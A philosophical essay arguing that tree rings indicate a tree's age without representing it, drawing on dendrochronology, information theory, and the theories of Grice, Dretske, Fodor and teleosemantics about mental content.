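# Representation and indication: why tree rings track a tree's age without representing it

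## What tree rings show, and to whom

In the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a representation is a state that stands for something within a system, as a line on a map stands for a road. Indication is a weaker relation. One thing indicates another when the two vary together reliably and for a reason, as smoke indicates fire, whether or not anyone uses the connection. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what turns an indicator into a representation. The dispute matters outside philosophy because neuroscientists and AI researchers keep finding states inside brains and artificial neural networks that vary with something outside, and they commonly describe those states as representing it.

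Tree rings are a stock example in this literature. The number of rings in a trunk varies with the tree's age closely enough that a person who looks at the stump can use them as evidence and make a fair estimate. The rings are not evidence for the tree itself, since no known process in it counts them or runs differently because there are forty rather than thirty.

### How rings form and how counts go wrong

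A tree thickens through its cambium, a thin layer of dividing cells between the wood and the bark. *Biological Basis of Tree-Ring Formation* (Rathgeber, Cuny and Fonti, 2016) describes the cambium's yearly cycle outside the tropics. In winter it is dormant and only three to six cells deep. In spring, as the days grow longer and warmer, its cells begin to divide. The new wood cells swell, thicken their walls and stiffen them with lignin. Most then die, leaving the hollow tubes that carry water up the trunk. Growth peaks around the summer solstice, roughly when the wide-celled earlywood of spring gives way to denser latewood. Growth stops in autumn, and the next spring's earlywood forms directly against the old latewood. People count the sharp edges between the two. In the tropics, a dry season can have the same effect as a winter.

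Rathgeber and colleagues also list what wood does for a tree. It holds up the leaves, carries water and nutrients from the roots, stores carbohydrates and other compounds, and helps keep out pathogens. They do not list keeping a record of the years. Each ring is useful to the tree as wood, but its place in the sequence is of no use to the tree.

A ring count is usually very good evidence of a tree's age. *Widespread locally-absent rings in tree-ring records across the Northern Hemisphere* (2012), a synthesis of more than 2,300 records from the last thousand years, found one absent ring for every 240 visible ones. Poleward of 50° N the ratio was 1 to 2,500, and more than half of the records had no absent rings. Oaks and spruces very rarely skip a ring, but pines and Douglas firs often do. *Millennium-Scale Crossdating and Inter-Annual Climate Sensitivities of Standing California Redwoods*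 reports that coast redwoods in California lack at least 4.4% of their rings and giant sequoias only 0.2%.

A ring goes missing when drought, fire or insects keep part of the cambium dormant for a whole growing season. In *Missing Rings, Synchronous Growth, and Ecological Disturbance*, Leland, Hom and colleagues (2016) analysed cores from 567 pitch pines in a New Jersey plantation, all 36 years old and raised from seed of different origins. Depending on the origin, between 3.6% and 11.8% of the rings for 1980 to 2009 were missing. The ring for 1992, when insects appear to have stripped the trees, was absent from 43% of the trees in the least affected group and from every tree in the worst affected. The team had examined about 180 trees before realising that most of them lacked that ring. A ring missing near the ground was often present higher up the trunk. In wild pines beside the plantation,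 only 17% of the sections cut near the ground had a complete ring for 1999, compared with 95% of those cut near the top.

False rings cause the opposite error. A dry spell in mid-season halts growth, and when growth resumes, the wood has an extra boundary that looks like the end of a year. Olive trees are notorious for this. In *Olive Tree-Ring Problematic Dating*, Cherubini, Humbel and colleagues (2013) asked ten experts to count the rings in discs from five olive trunks on Santorini. For one disc, the counts ranged from 7 to 21, two experts could give no age, and one counted 11 rings along one radius and 21 along another. Neutron imaging had the same problem, so Cherubini and colleagues concluded that the difficulty lay in the biology of the wood, not in the methods of detection. An olive branch buried by the Bronze Age eruption of Thera once seemed to offer a precise date for the eruption,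 but *Olive shrub buried on Therasia supports a mid-16th century BCE date* describes that sample as highly controversial because olives do not necessarily form one ring a year.

For this reason specialists line up the sequences of wide and narrow rings from many trees in an area, a procedure called crossdating. If a tree lacks a ring for one year, its sequence no longer matches those of its neighbours. The results are accurate to the year. In *Tree rings reveal globally coherent signature of cosmogenic radiocarbon events*, Büntgen, Wacker and colleagues (2018) measured radiocarbon in 484 individual rings. Bursts of cosmic radiation had abruptly raised atmospheric radiocarbon in 774 and 993, and the increases appeared in the rings dated to those years in 44 records from five continents. They add that this cannot guarantee the dates of measurements from single trees. A crossdated chronology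 is thus much better evidence than the ring count from one trunk, which is good evidence in an oak, middling in a pitch pine and poor in an olive.

### Covariation, measured in bits

Two things covary when they vary together, so that the state of one is evidence about the state of the other. Information theory provides a measure of how strong the evidence is. It starts from entropy, written H, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

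H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the values that X can take, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces, on average, the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose that half the trees in a wood are young and half are old, and that a person sorting them by their rings misclassifies 10% of each group. Let X be the true age class and Y the reading. Before the reading, young and old are equally likely, so H(X) is 1 bit. After the reading, the chosen class has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty, H(X|Y), is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The reading therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about age, which means that a method that is right 90% of the time removes only a little more than half of the uncertainty.

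Describing real trees takes more than two age classes, and dendrochronologists have begun to state ages as probabilities. *Statistical age determination of tree rings* (Ricker, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2020) does this for tropical hardwoods. Only 6.6% of 1,325 cores from Mexico's national forest inventory had clear ring boundaries, so the method gives each boundary a probability of being truly annual. In one invented example, a core has one certain boundary after the starting point, two visible but doubtful ones with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, and a suspected missing one with a probability of 0.2. The expected age is the sum of these probabilities, 2.8 years. The most likely age is three years, at 57%, followed by two years at 28%, four at 13% and one at 2%. The entropy of this distribution, about 1.5 bits, measures the uncertainty about age that remains after someone has studied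 the core.

Mutual information does not depend on whether a reading is right, which matters for representation. A sorter who called every old tree young and every young tree old would still produce readings that carry the full 1 bit, because anyone who knew of the habit could tell from each reading whether the tree was old or young.

Mutual information is also symmetric, so a tree's age carries exactly as much information about its rings as the rings carry about its age. This is a little harder to see in the first example, because the errors there ran equally in both directions. Suppose instead that missing rings are the only problem, so that one old tree in five reads as young while no young tree reads as old. The overall error rate is still 10%. Learning the reading reduces uncertainty about the age from 1 bit to 0.39, a gain of 0.61. Learning the age reduces uncertainty about the reading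 from 0.97 bits to 0.36, which is also a gain of 0.61. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that representation is not normally symmetric, since a word can represent a thing but the thing does not usually represent the word. Similarly, hardly anyone would say that a tree's age represents its rings. If representation is a one-way relation, it cannot consist of mutual information alone.

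### Two senses of "means"

People say that twelve rings mean twelve years and that a red light means stop. The philosopher Paul Grice separated these two uses of "mean" in *Meaning* (1957). He began with the sentence "Those spots mean measles." Nobody can sensibly add that the patient does not have measles, because in that case the spots did not mean measles. Grice called this natural meaning.

His contrasting example was a signal on a bus, where three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full. A speaker can add that the bus is half empty and that the conductor has made a mistake. The bell still meant that the bus was full, but what it meant was false. Grice called this non-natural meaning and gave further tests for it. One can infer from the bell that somebody, the conductor, meant something or at least should have, but one can't infer this from the spots. One can also put the bell's message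 in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), while the spots have no message to quote.

Grice then explained non-natural meaning through speakers' intentions. To mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to affect an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. This helps explain what bells and sentences mean, but it helps less with thoughts, because it assumes minds whose intentions already have content. Thoughts can be false, so any meaning they have cannot be natural. Philosophers who wanted to explain thought kept Grice's distinction but looked for a different explanation of non-natural meaning.

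Tree rings, like measles spots, have natural meaning by Grice's tests. Nobody meant anything by them, and saying "these twelve rings mean that the tree was twelve, but it was fourteen" is as odd as saying "those spots mean measles, but he doesn't have measles."

### Who is wrong when a ring is missing

Suppose a forester takes a core near the base of one of the New Jersey pines, counts 33 rings and writes "33 years" in a notebook. The pine is 36, so the forester's belief and the notebook entry are both false. The tree made no mistake. It failed to grow wood at that height in three seasons, which may have been bad for the tree, but this was a failure of growth rather than accuracy.

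The ink of the notebook entry is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. The entry's content is that the tree is 33 years old, so the entry is correct only if the tree is that age. The consumer is whoever reads the entry and acts on it, such as a colleague who decides which trees to fell. Because the tree is not 33 years old, the entry is a misrepresentation. In a brain, the vehicle might be the firing rate of a neuron, and in an artificial network it might be the activation of a few units.

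Failing to separate vehicle from content confuses even specialists. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for researchers who study the insides of AI systems, gives their use of the word "feature" as an example. Sometimes they use it for a part of the network, such as a group of units that responds to dog heads, and sometimes for what the units respond to, the dog heads in the picture. What a network represents and which part of it represents that content are separate questions that may need different methods to answer.

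We can apply the same four terms to the trunk. The rings could serve as a vehicle, but the trunk would misrepresent its age if their content were "this tree is 33 years old" and be accurate if it were "wood grew here in 33 seasons". Nothing in the tree favours either reading, because the tree has no consumer, meaning no part that takes in the number of rings and fares better or worse depending on whether it matches the age. Without a consumer, it is hard to see what could fix the content, and without fixed content the trunk cannot misrepresent anything.

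A dispute among climate scientists shows the same division of blame on a much larger scale. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 caused the "Year Without a Summer", and in 2012 Michael Mann and colleagues argued that the cold had stopped growth in trees near their limit, so that the ring for 1816 was missing. *On the AD 1815 Tambora eruption* (St. George and Anchukaitis 2015) reviews the evidence against this, including the radiocarbon jump of 774 and 775, which appears where the accepted dates put it. If Mann's group had been right, the affected chronologies would have been off by one year for every ring before the eruption, because of a mistake people had made in dating the rings rather than any error in the trees.

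People do use tree rings, and the rings then have a consumer. *Evidence for European presence in the Americas in ad 1021* describes how researchers found the radiocarbon jump of 993 in wood from a Norse site, then counted the rings from there to the bark edge to get the year someone felled the tree. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, discusses a comparable case, a "weather rock" that hangs from a tree outside an Australian club. A sign explains that when the rock is wet it is raining, and when it swings it is windy. The rock carries information about the weather just as a thermometer carries information about temperature, but someone made the thermometer for that purpose. Müller asks whether even the thermometer is a representation in itself or only one for its makers.

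Philosophers would call any meaning the rings have in the laboratory derived. Rings can stand for years because dendrochronologists treat them that way, much as a red octagon means stop by convention among drivers. It seems fair to say that rings represent age to a dendrochronologist, but it does not follow that they represent anything to the tree. When people say that activity in the visual cortex represents an edge, they are making the second kind of claim, since no outside reader is interpreting the cortex.

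### The example in philosophy

Leonardo da Vinci wrote that the circles in sawn branches show a tree's age in years, and that their thickness shows which years were wetter or drier. Rabern (2017) quotes this remark at the start of *Tree-ring semantics*, a short and evidently playful paper that treats the cross-section of a trunk as a sentence. The pith has the value 0, each ring adds 1, and the bark turns the total n into the claim that the tree is n years old. A trunk with seven rings is therefore true of a tree if and only if the tree is seven years old. A pitch pine with a missing ring would be a false sentence by these rules, but this apparent misrepresentation comes from the rule for bark, which Rabern supplied. The same trunk would be true if that rule used "at least n seasons of growth" instead of "n years old".

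In the modern debate the example goes back to Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the search for a causal theory of content, on which thoughts are about things because those things cause them in the right way. A tree may form no ring in a bad season, so Stampe added the condition that if conditions are normal, n rings mean that the tree was n years old when it died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that "there is a sense in which" the rings represent the age, and treats them, along with smoke and fire, as a starting point that a theory of thought would have to refine. The appeal to normal conditions works tolerably well for trees but runs into difficulties with thoughts. For example, a dog seen in good light causes both an image on the retina and a thought, and normal conditions alone do not explain why the thought is about the dog and not about the image.

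Fred Dretske, for whom a representation is an indicator with the job of indicating, defined indication strictly. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, summarises the definition: an indicator occurs only when the thing it indicates occurs, so, as with Grice's spots, there is no such thing as a false indication. Stich includes tree rings in a list of everyday indicators and says that they indicate growth. The rings of the New Jersey pines are faultless indicators of growth, since where there is no ring there was no growth at that point on the trunk, but they don't indicate age in Dretske's strict sense, because a count of 33 can occur in a tree of 36. On the looser definition, which requires only reliable covariation that holds for a reason, the count in an oak indicates age but the count in a Santorini olive hardly does. Stich adds that most indicators are "simply ignored", as the rings in a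 living tree are.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that much of cognition involves no content, deny that covariation can amount to content, however reliable it is. According to *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the book sets the challenge of explaining truth, reference and accuracy in naturalistic terms. The journal's review of their later book, *Evolving Enactivism*, distinguishes A's covarying lawfully with B from A's meaning B. On this view, the stump's rings covary with the tree's age but have no content. At the opposite extreme, *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines use the word "representation", describes a concept so permissive that any internal state represents whatever it carries information about, whether or not the information affects behaviour. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents excitement or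 anxiety, and it is difficult to see why the rings in a trunk should not represent the tree's age.

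## The view that carrying information is enough

Few philosophers defend such a permissive concept of representation as an account of thought, but many scientists work with it. Its best foundation is the theory of information in Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, complained that cognitive scientists tended to treat information as something minds impose on otherwise meaningless events. He thought this assumed what needed explaining, namely how some physical systems come to interpret anything. He wanted a kind of information that existed before minds and from which minds could have developed.

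### A relation that needs no interpreter

Dretske's definition has two clauses. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is the thing the signal concerns, F is a property it may have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal must guarantee that s is F, and the receiver must not have been certain of this beforehand. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that some petrol is left only if the probability that some is left, given the reading, is 1.

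Both clauses matter for the New Jersey pines. Leaving false rings aside, a core with 33 rings guarantees only that the tree is at least 33 years old, so it carries only that information about the tree's age. But a forester who has the planting records already knows this, so the second clause fails and the core doesn't carry that information for the forester.

Referring to what the receiver knows seems to make information depend on minds again. Dretske replied that this knowledge came from earlier signals, to which the same definition applies. Tracing it back, he argued, eventually leads to information that depends on no prior knowledge. Scarantino points out in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that nobody seems to have worked out the details.

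The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in because it would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F. It carries no information about another room that happens to be at the same temperature.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red (0.91) and the information that it is large (0.91) without carrying the information that it is both, since the probability of both could be under 0.9. Second, information could be lost along a chain. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A only about 83% likely, which is below the threshold even though each link is above it. Dretske thought that a copy of a copy should keep the original information, and called this the xerox principle. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from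 a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that the person has the information that it is.

Real signals rarely give certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, made this his central objection, though he did not think it fatal to the general plan. Dretske's answer was that we hold some conditions fixed when we judge a signal, just as we call a refrigerator empty without counting the air in it. The spring in a voltmeter could start behaving like putty, but nobody includes that possibility when working out how reliable the meter is. Scarantino replies that quite ordinary possibilities are enough to spoil certainty. A doorbell does not guarantee a visitor, because children sometimes ring and run away. He proposes instead that a signal carries information about a state of affairs whenever it changes the probability of that state,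 given some background data. Leaving the background data unwritten, the amount in bits is

log₂ [P(s is F | r) / P(s is F)]

and mutual information is the average of this quantity over all the signals and states.

On either version, information is a physical relation that researchers can measure and that holds whether or not anyone notices it. Fuel gauges, photoreceptors and neurons all carry it. On Dretske's version, it also has some of the selectivity of thought. If all the spheres in a place are plastic only by coincidence, a neuron can carry the information that an object is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, much as a person can believe that it is a sphere without believing that it is plastic.

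### Why scientists use the word this way

A permissive definition suits machine learning, where researchers call the activity in a network's hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) a representation of the input. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange, Richmond and colleagues explain that this lets researchers study what makes one representation better than another without first arguing about which states count as representations. By one standard, for instance, a good representation keeps everything in the input that matters for a task and drops everything else. A layer that doesn't meet this standard still counts as a representation, though a poor one.

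The claim appeals to neuroscientists partly because it is easy to test. They present a series of stimuli, record the response to each, and check whether the responses depend on the stimuli. Many then write as if later parts of the brain used the information, which such an experiment cannot show. In *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend liberal use of the word "representation" on other grounds. They argue that nobody yet knows what a successful explanation of perception or memory will look like, so it is too early to rule candidates out. But their own example suggests that neuroscientists don't count every dependence as representation. Pressing on an eye produces flashes, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say that these cells represent light but don't say that they represent pressure, because only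 the response to light has a recognised role in seeing.

### Three levels

Baker and colleagues call the permissive concept Level 1 and describe two others. When a rat looks for food in a maze, any state of its brain that carries information about the maze represents the maze at Level 1, including one that varies with the texture of the walls. With this concept, researchers can ask what information is present in the brain and where.

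At Level 2, a state represents something only if the information it carries is potentially usable, meaning that it bears on the animal's goals, has a format that other parts of the brain could read, or both. Wall texture therefore counts if the rat might climb out, but not if its task is to follow the corridors. As for format, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but only a very complicated decoder could extract it, whereas a simple one can do so at later stages of vision. This change counts as progress at Level 2. It doesn't at Level 1, because processing can preserve or lose information about the input but never add any. At Level 2, researchers can also ask how a system could possibly perform a task with the information it has. They usually test this by training a simple decoder, or probe, on recorded activity.

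At Level 3, a state represents something only if the system uses that state. Researchers can then ask how the system actually performs the task and which state caused a particular mistake. Answering these questions often requires intervening on the state itself, which is hard to do precisely in a brain. Level 3 also excludes some states that matter for learning. For example, a person may memorise a foreign phrase by its sound without understanding it, and the stored pattern will have little effect on what they do until they learn more of the language.

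Baker and colleagues deny that the later levels are more correct than the earlier ones, since each serves research that the others don't. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they thought at and which they published at. Some thought about representations at a higher level than they published, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was informal, and Baker and colleagues conclude only that the levels mark real distinctions. But it also suggests that some researchers who publish at Level 1 would like to know about use and are settling for what they can show.

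Different projects may well need different concepts of representation. But beliefs and perceptions can be wrong, and a concept that does not allow for error will not help much to explain them.

### A horse detector that is never wrong

Suppose an animal has an internal state, H, that horses reliably trigger, and we want to say that H means "horse". One dark night a cow triggers H. We would naturally say that the animal has mistaken the cow for a horse, and that H is false on this occasion.

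If H's content is whatever H carries information about, we cannot describe the case this way. On Dretske's definition, H carries information only about what it guarantees. Since a cow in the dark has just triggered H, it guarantees at most that there is either a horse or a cow in the dark. The content of H must therefore be "horse or cow in the dark", and since the animal is looking at a cow in the dark, H is true. If a donkey in fog later triggers H, the content expands to include donkeys in fog, and H is true again. Every would-be error becomes part of the content, so there are no errors.

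Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content turns into a list joined by "or". Fodor (1984) gave the problem its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. He observed that correlations can be more or less reliable, but that there is no such thing as a miscorrelation. He also argued more generally that only things that actually happen can cause anything, so if whatever causes a state is also what makes it true, the state must be true.

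Scarantino's weaker definition does not remove the problem. Suppose the animal meets 1,000 things. A hundred are horses, and H fires at 95 of them. Ten are cows in the dark, and H fires at five of them and at nothing else. When H fires, the probability of a horse rises from 10% to 95%, a gain of 3.25 bits. The probability of a cow in the dark rises from 1% to 5%, a gain of 2.32 bits, and the probability of one or the other rises from 11% to 100%, a gain of 3.18 bits. H therefore carries information about all three. "Horse" has a slightly higher figure than the other two, but the content of H cannot be defined as whatever has the highest figure, because any condition that always triggers H has the highest figure possible. If H fires at every horse in full daylight, the gain for "horse in full daylight" is 3.32 bits, and under that definition H would be false of every horse that the animal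 correctly spots at dusk.

One way to rescue this idea is to limit what a state can refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, on which a state of this sort refers to the natural kind whose members trigger it most reliably. Horses are a natural kind, while horses in full daylight and horses-or-cows-in-the-dark are not, so H means "horse". But the theory has trouble with other cases. The question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a child think of pigs more reliably than pigs do, and if questions count as a natural kind, the theory would imply that the child's thought is about the question.

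Dretske knew that information cannot be false, and he compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. He never claimed that a belief is simply a state that carries information. In his 1981 theory, a state acquires its content during a period of learning. A child sees birds and other things, and a teacher corrects the child's mistakes until a state in the child's head responds to the information that something is a bird. From then on, the state means "bird". If an aeroplane triggers it later, the child has a false belief.

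The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Fodor with the objection that the same aeroplane would have triggered the state if it had flown over just before the training ended, so the child may just as well have learned "bird or aeroplane". Replying that the teacher meant to teach "bird" would explain the content of the child's state by relying on the content of the teacher's intention. Cohen lists further difficulties in *Information and Content*: innate content has no learning period, and a child who has seen only pictures of aardvarks can still learn that "aardvark" means the animal and not the picture. Dretske and several others turned to functions for a solution, but Fodor looked for one that used only causes.

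### Fodor's repair

Fodor's proposal, which he first published in 1987, starts from the thought that errors depend on correct cases. Cows in the dark trigger H only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering H, cows in the dark would stop too. But the animal might learn to tell the two apart at night, and then cows would no longer trigger H while horses still did. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the theory gives three conditions that are together sufficient for H to mean "horse":

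1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. If anything other than a horse causes H, its doing so depends on horses causing H, and the dependence does not run the other way.
3. The dependence holds at the time in question, and is not merely a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, yet salivation does not mean "food". After training, the bell would still make the dog salivate for a while even if food no longer did, so the bell's effect depends only on the effect food had in the past.

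Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates one-way dependence with names: paging depends on naming, but not the reverse. In the same way, horses could trigger H even if cows did not, but cows could not trigger H unless horses did. This rules out "horse or cow in the dark" as the content of H, since that connection depends on the one with horses. The theory also covers causes that are not errors. A thought about saddles may make the animal's owner think of horses, but only because horses can do so too, so saddles are not part of the content.

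All this depends on which causal laws would still hold if others did not. It does not matter what the animal does with H, what H is for, or whether any other part of the brain uses it. If the theory works, a state can have a definite content, and be wrong, even if it has no consumer.

### Whether the dependence runs one way

Robert Cummins doubts that Fodor's asymmetry explains content. In *Covariance II* he discusses shrews that trigger a state meaning "mouse", but his argument applies equally well to cows and horses. Horses trigger H because they look horsey, and so do cows in the dark. The connection between horses and H can break in two places. If the horsey look stops triggering H, cows in the dark stop triggering it too, as Fodor needs. But if horses stop looking horsey, perhaps because of a disfiguring disease, cows in the dark will still trigger H. The connection between cows and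 H can also break in two places, and horses are unaffected only if the break is that cows stop looking horsey in the dark. Fodor therefore gets his asymmetry by breaking the horse connection after the horsey look and the cow connection before it. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against this, but he finds it hard to believe that so contrived a pair of conditions explains the state's content.

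In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian puts the theory in terms of possible worlds, which at least gives a rule for choosing between the breaks. H means "horse" if some world in which only horses cause H is nearer to ours than any world in which other things cause H and horses don't. This rule does not obviously favour Fodor, since a disease of horses seems no more remote a possibility than an animal with better night vision. Boghossian's own objection is that the theory now requires a situation in which nothing but horses could cause H. Fodor had criticised his rivals for relying on such situations, because nobody could describe one without already knowing what the state meant.

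Retinal images, which were a problem for Stampe's normal conditions, are also a problem for Fodor. Horses trigger H only by producing these images, and the images would trigger H even if something else produced them. H's connection with horses therefore seems to depend on its connection with images, which would make H mean "horsey image". Fodor answered that there is no fixed set of images for the content to be about. Someone who knows enough can recognise a cow from a whiff, a glimpse or a sound, and almost any stimulus could play this part on some occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this answer only replaces one problem with another. If many separate routes lead to H, breaking any one of them leaves the others intact, and there may be no single law on which all the rest depend. Fodor's answer also works better for people than for simple detectors. If H responds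 to just one kind of image, the theory still seems to make H about that image.

Adams and Aizawa, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, point out that some causes of H do not depend on horses at all. An electrode in the right place would presumably make H fire whether or not horses did. The same is true of practically any brain state, so the second condition would hardly ever hold. Rupert's theory avoids this problem because it counts only what has actually triggered a state during an individual's life, and for few people does that include an electrode. Adams and Aizawa also describe cases in which the dependence runs both ways. Before chemists could distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite, people called both of them jade. Anything that stopped jadeite from triggering the thought of jade would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa, so under Fodor's conditions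 the thought could mean neither.

Even if the dependence does run one way, something has to explain why. H is a pattern of electrical and chemical activity in a brain, and we would expect many things to be able to cause it independently. The obvious explanation is that the animal takes the cow for a horse and that H is its way of representing horses. But this assumes the content that the dependence was supposed to explain. Cummins makes a similar point in *Covariance II* with a story about Broomhilda, a girl whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one, and she learns to catch them by practising on shrews. She trains only because the tribe needs mice, but her internal state would have no connection with mice if it had none with shrews. Neither connection is more basic, yet Cummins thinks that the state clearly means "mouse". Fodor replied that only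 her present dispositions count, however she acquired them, a reply Cummins calls rather ad hoc. In the story, the state seems to mean "mouse" because mice work in the potion and shrews don't, and a theory that leaves out use can't take that into account.

### What the view costs

A defender of Level 1 can reject all these repairs and accept that representations, in this sense, are never wrong. One drawback is that they lose some familiar explanations. A person who puts on glasses with prisms that flip the image will at first reach to the left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system has misrepresented where the object is. But the visual system carries as much information about the object as it did before, so, as Baker and colleagues point out, nothing at Level 1 counts as misrepresentation. Level 1 also fits imagination and hallucination poorly, because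 it is unclear what in the world an imagined scene could carry information about.

Another problem is that each state represents many things at once. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a small element of some texture, and at Level 1 it represents all of them. Dretske's 1981 theory narrowed such lists by counting only the most specific piece of information as the content. The sound of a doorbell, for example, carries the information that the bell is ringing and, through it, the information that someone is pressing the button. Cohen shows that this rule can leave no content at all, because if two conditions must always occur together, the information about each is contained in the information about the other, and neither qualifies. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics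 a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan makes a related complaint about both informational theories and theories that appeal to functions. Whatever relation these theories use to link a thought to cows also links it to stages in the lives of cows, so none of them picks out a content as precise as people ordinarily assume thoughts to have.

The view also implies that representations are almost everywhere. Green leaves would represent past sunlight, just as tree rings would represent age and a heart rate would represent excitement. And since mutual information is symmetric, causes would represent their effects as well as effects representing their causes. Scarantino's definition has the same problem, because if a low barometer reading makes a storm five times as likely, a storm makes a low reading five times as likely. The weather would then represent the barometer, which Fodor took to be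 obviously false.

This isn't a problem for a computer scientist who wants to know which of two hidden layers keeps more of the information a task requires. It matters when someone takes the result to show what the network takes its surroundings to be like. At Level 1, saying that a layer represents its input means only that the layer's activity depends on the input, as a leaf's colour depends on the sun.

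## The view that a representation is an indicator with a job

In the paper *Misrepresentation* (1986) and the book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske later argued that a state represents some condition F when it has the function of indicating F. A function, in this sense, is the job something is supposed to do, as a heart is supposed to pump blood. Philosophers call theories that explain content by functions teleosemantics.

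Functions are useful here because a thing can have one and fail to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the pineal gland, whose function is to secrete melatonin. A damaged gland may be unable to secrete any, but it still has that function, which is why we call it damaged. Most defenders of teleosemantics explain this by history, taking a gland's function to be whatever earlier glands did that led natural selection to preserve them.

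Indication in Dretske's strict sense can never be false. But a state whose job is to indicate F can fail to do so, and Dretske holds that this failure makes a representation false.

### Jobs with and without a designer

Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms or cools. At a chosen temperature it closes a switch that turns on the furnace. The curve of the strip indicates the temperature. The length of every copper pipe in the house does too, because it changes very slightly with temperature. But an engineer put the strip in the circuit because of what its curve indicates. The strip therefore has the job of indicating the temperature and, on Dretske's theory, represents it, while the pipes don't because they have no such job.

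Tree rings are like the pipes. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) describe a trunk with an unusually wide fifth ring. The ring indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year and, in a dry region, that the year was wet. But the fact that the ring indicates these things doesn't explain why any part of the tree works as it does.

The thermostat cannot be the basic case, however, because its job depends on an engineer whose beliefs and purposes already have content. Dretske needed jobs that arise without a designer, and natural selection can supply them. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, reports Dretske's example of a caterpillar that crawls in whatever direction makes the light equally strong on both its eyes. If it goes blind in one eye, it crawls in circles until it starves. Its genes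 fix the connection between light and movement, and no experience can change it. Dretske thought that genuine beliefs had to come from learning, where what a state indicates helps to explain the individual's own behaviour and not only its ancestors' survival.

### The rat in the Skinner box

A Skinner box is a cage with a light, a bar and a food dispenser. Suppose pressing the bar produces food only while the light is on. From the beginning, a hungry rat in the box has some internal state, C, that occurs when the light is on and not otherwise, because the rat can see. At this stage C doesn't influence whether the rat presses the bar.

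Eventually the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives. As this repeats, C gradually comes to cause the movements that press the bar, which Dretske calls M. Many other internal states, such as one that occurs when a fan hums, could have come to cause M. C did so because it indicated the light, and the food depended on the light. Dretske holds that C thereby acquires the function of indicating that the light is on. C now represents the light as being on, and because it also guides what the rat does, it counts as a simple belief. Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that the theory treats desire in a similar way. The rat's desire for food is its tendency to form such connections when a movement leads to food.

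Lockery and Stich checked whether nervous systems learn in a similar way. The best evidence at the time came from the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. Experimenters activated one sensory neuron together with a shock to the tail and another without a shock. Afterwards the first neuron produced a stronger gill response and the second did not, and later work located the change at the connection between the sensory and motor neurons. The slug's training differed from the rat's because the shock came whatever the slug did. But here too, one indicator among several gained more control over a movement because of what it was paired with. The connection already existed and only grew stronger, but this doesn't matter for Dretske's theory, which only has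 to explain why this indicator gained more control than the others.

### What "because of what it stands for" means

One way to explain why the rat presses the bar is to trace the chain of events from the light through the eye and brain to the paw. Dretske calls the event that starts such a chain the triggering cause. We can also ask why C leads to pressing the bar rather than to grooming or to nothing. Dretske calls whatever organised the rat this way, here its training, the structuring cause.

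Lockery and Stich illustrate the difference by imagining a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The triggering explanation is that the heat bent the strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started a motor. Even a complete physical account of these events would not explain why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend wanted to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

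Dretske needed this distinction because neuroscience may one day give a complete triggering explanation of every bodily movement, which seems to leave beliefs with nothing to explain. He gave beliefs a role in structuring explanations instead. He had to show that a state's meaning, and not just the state itself, makes a difference to behaviour.

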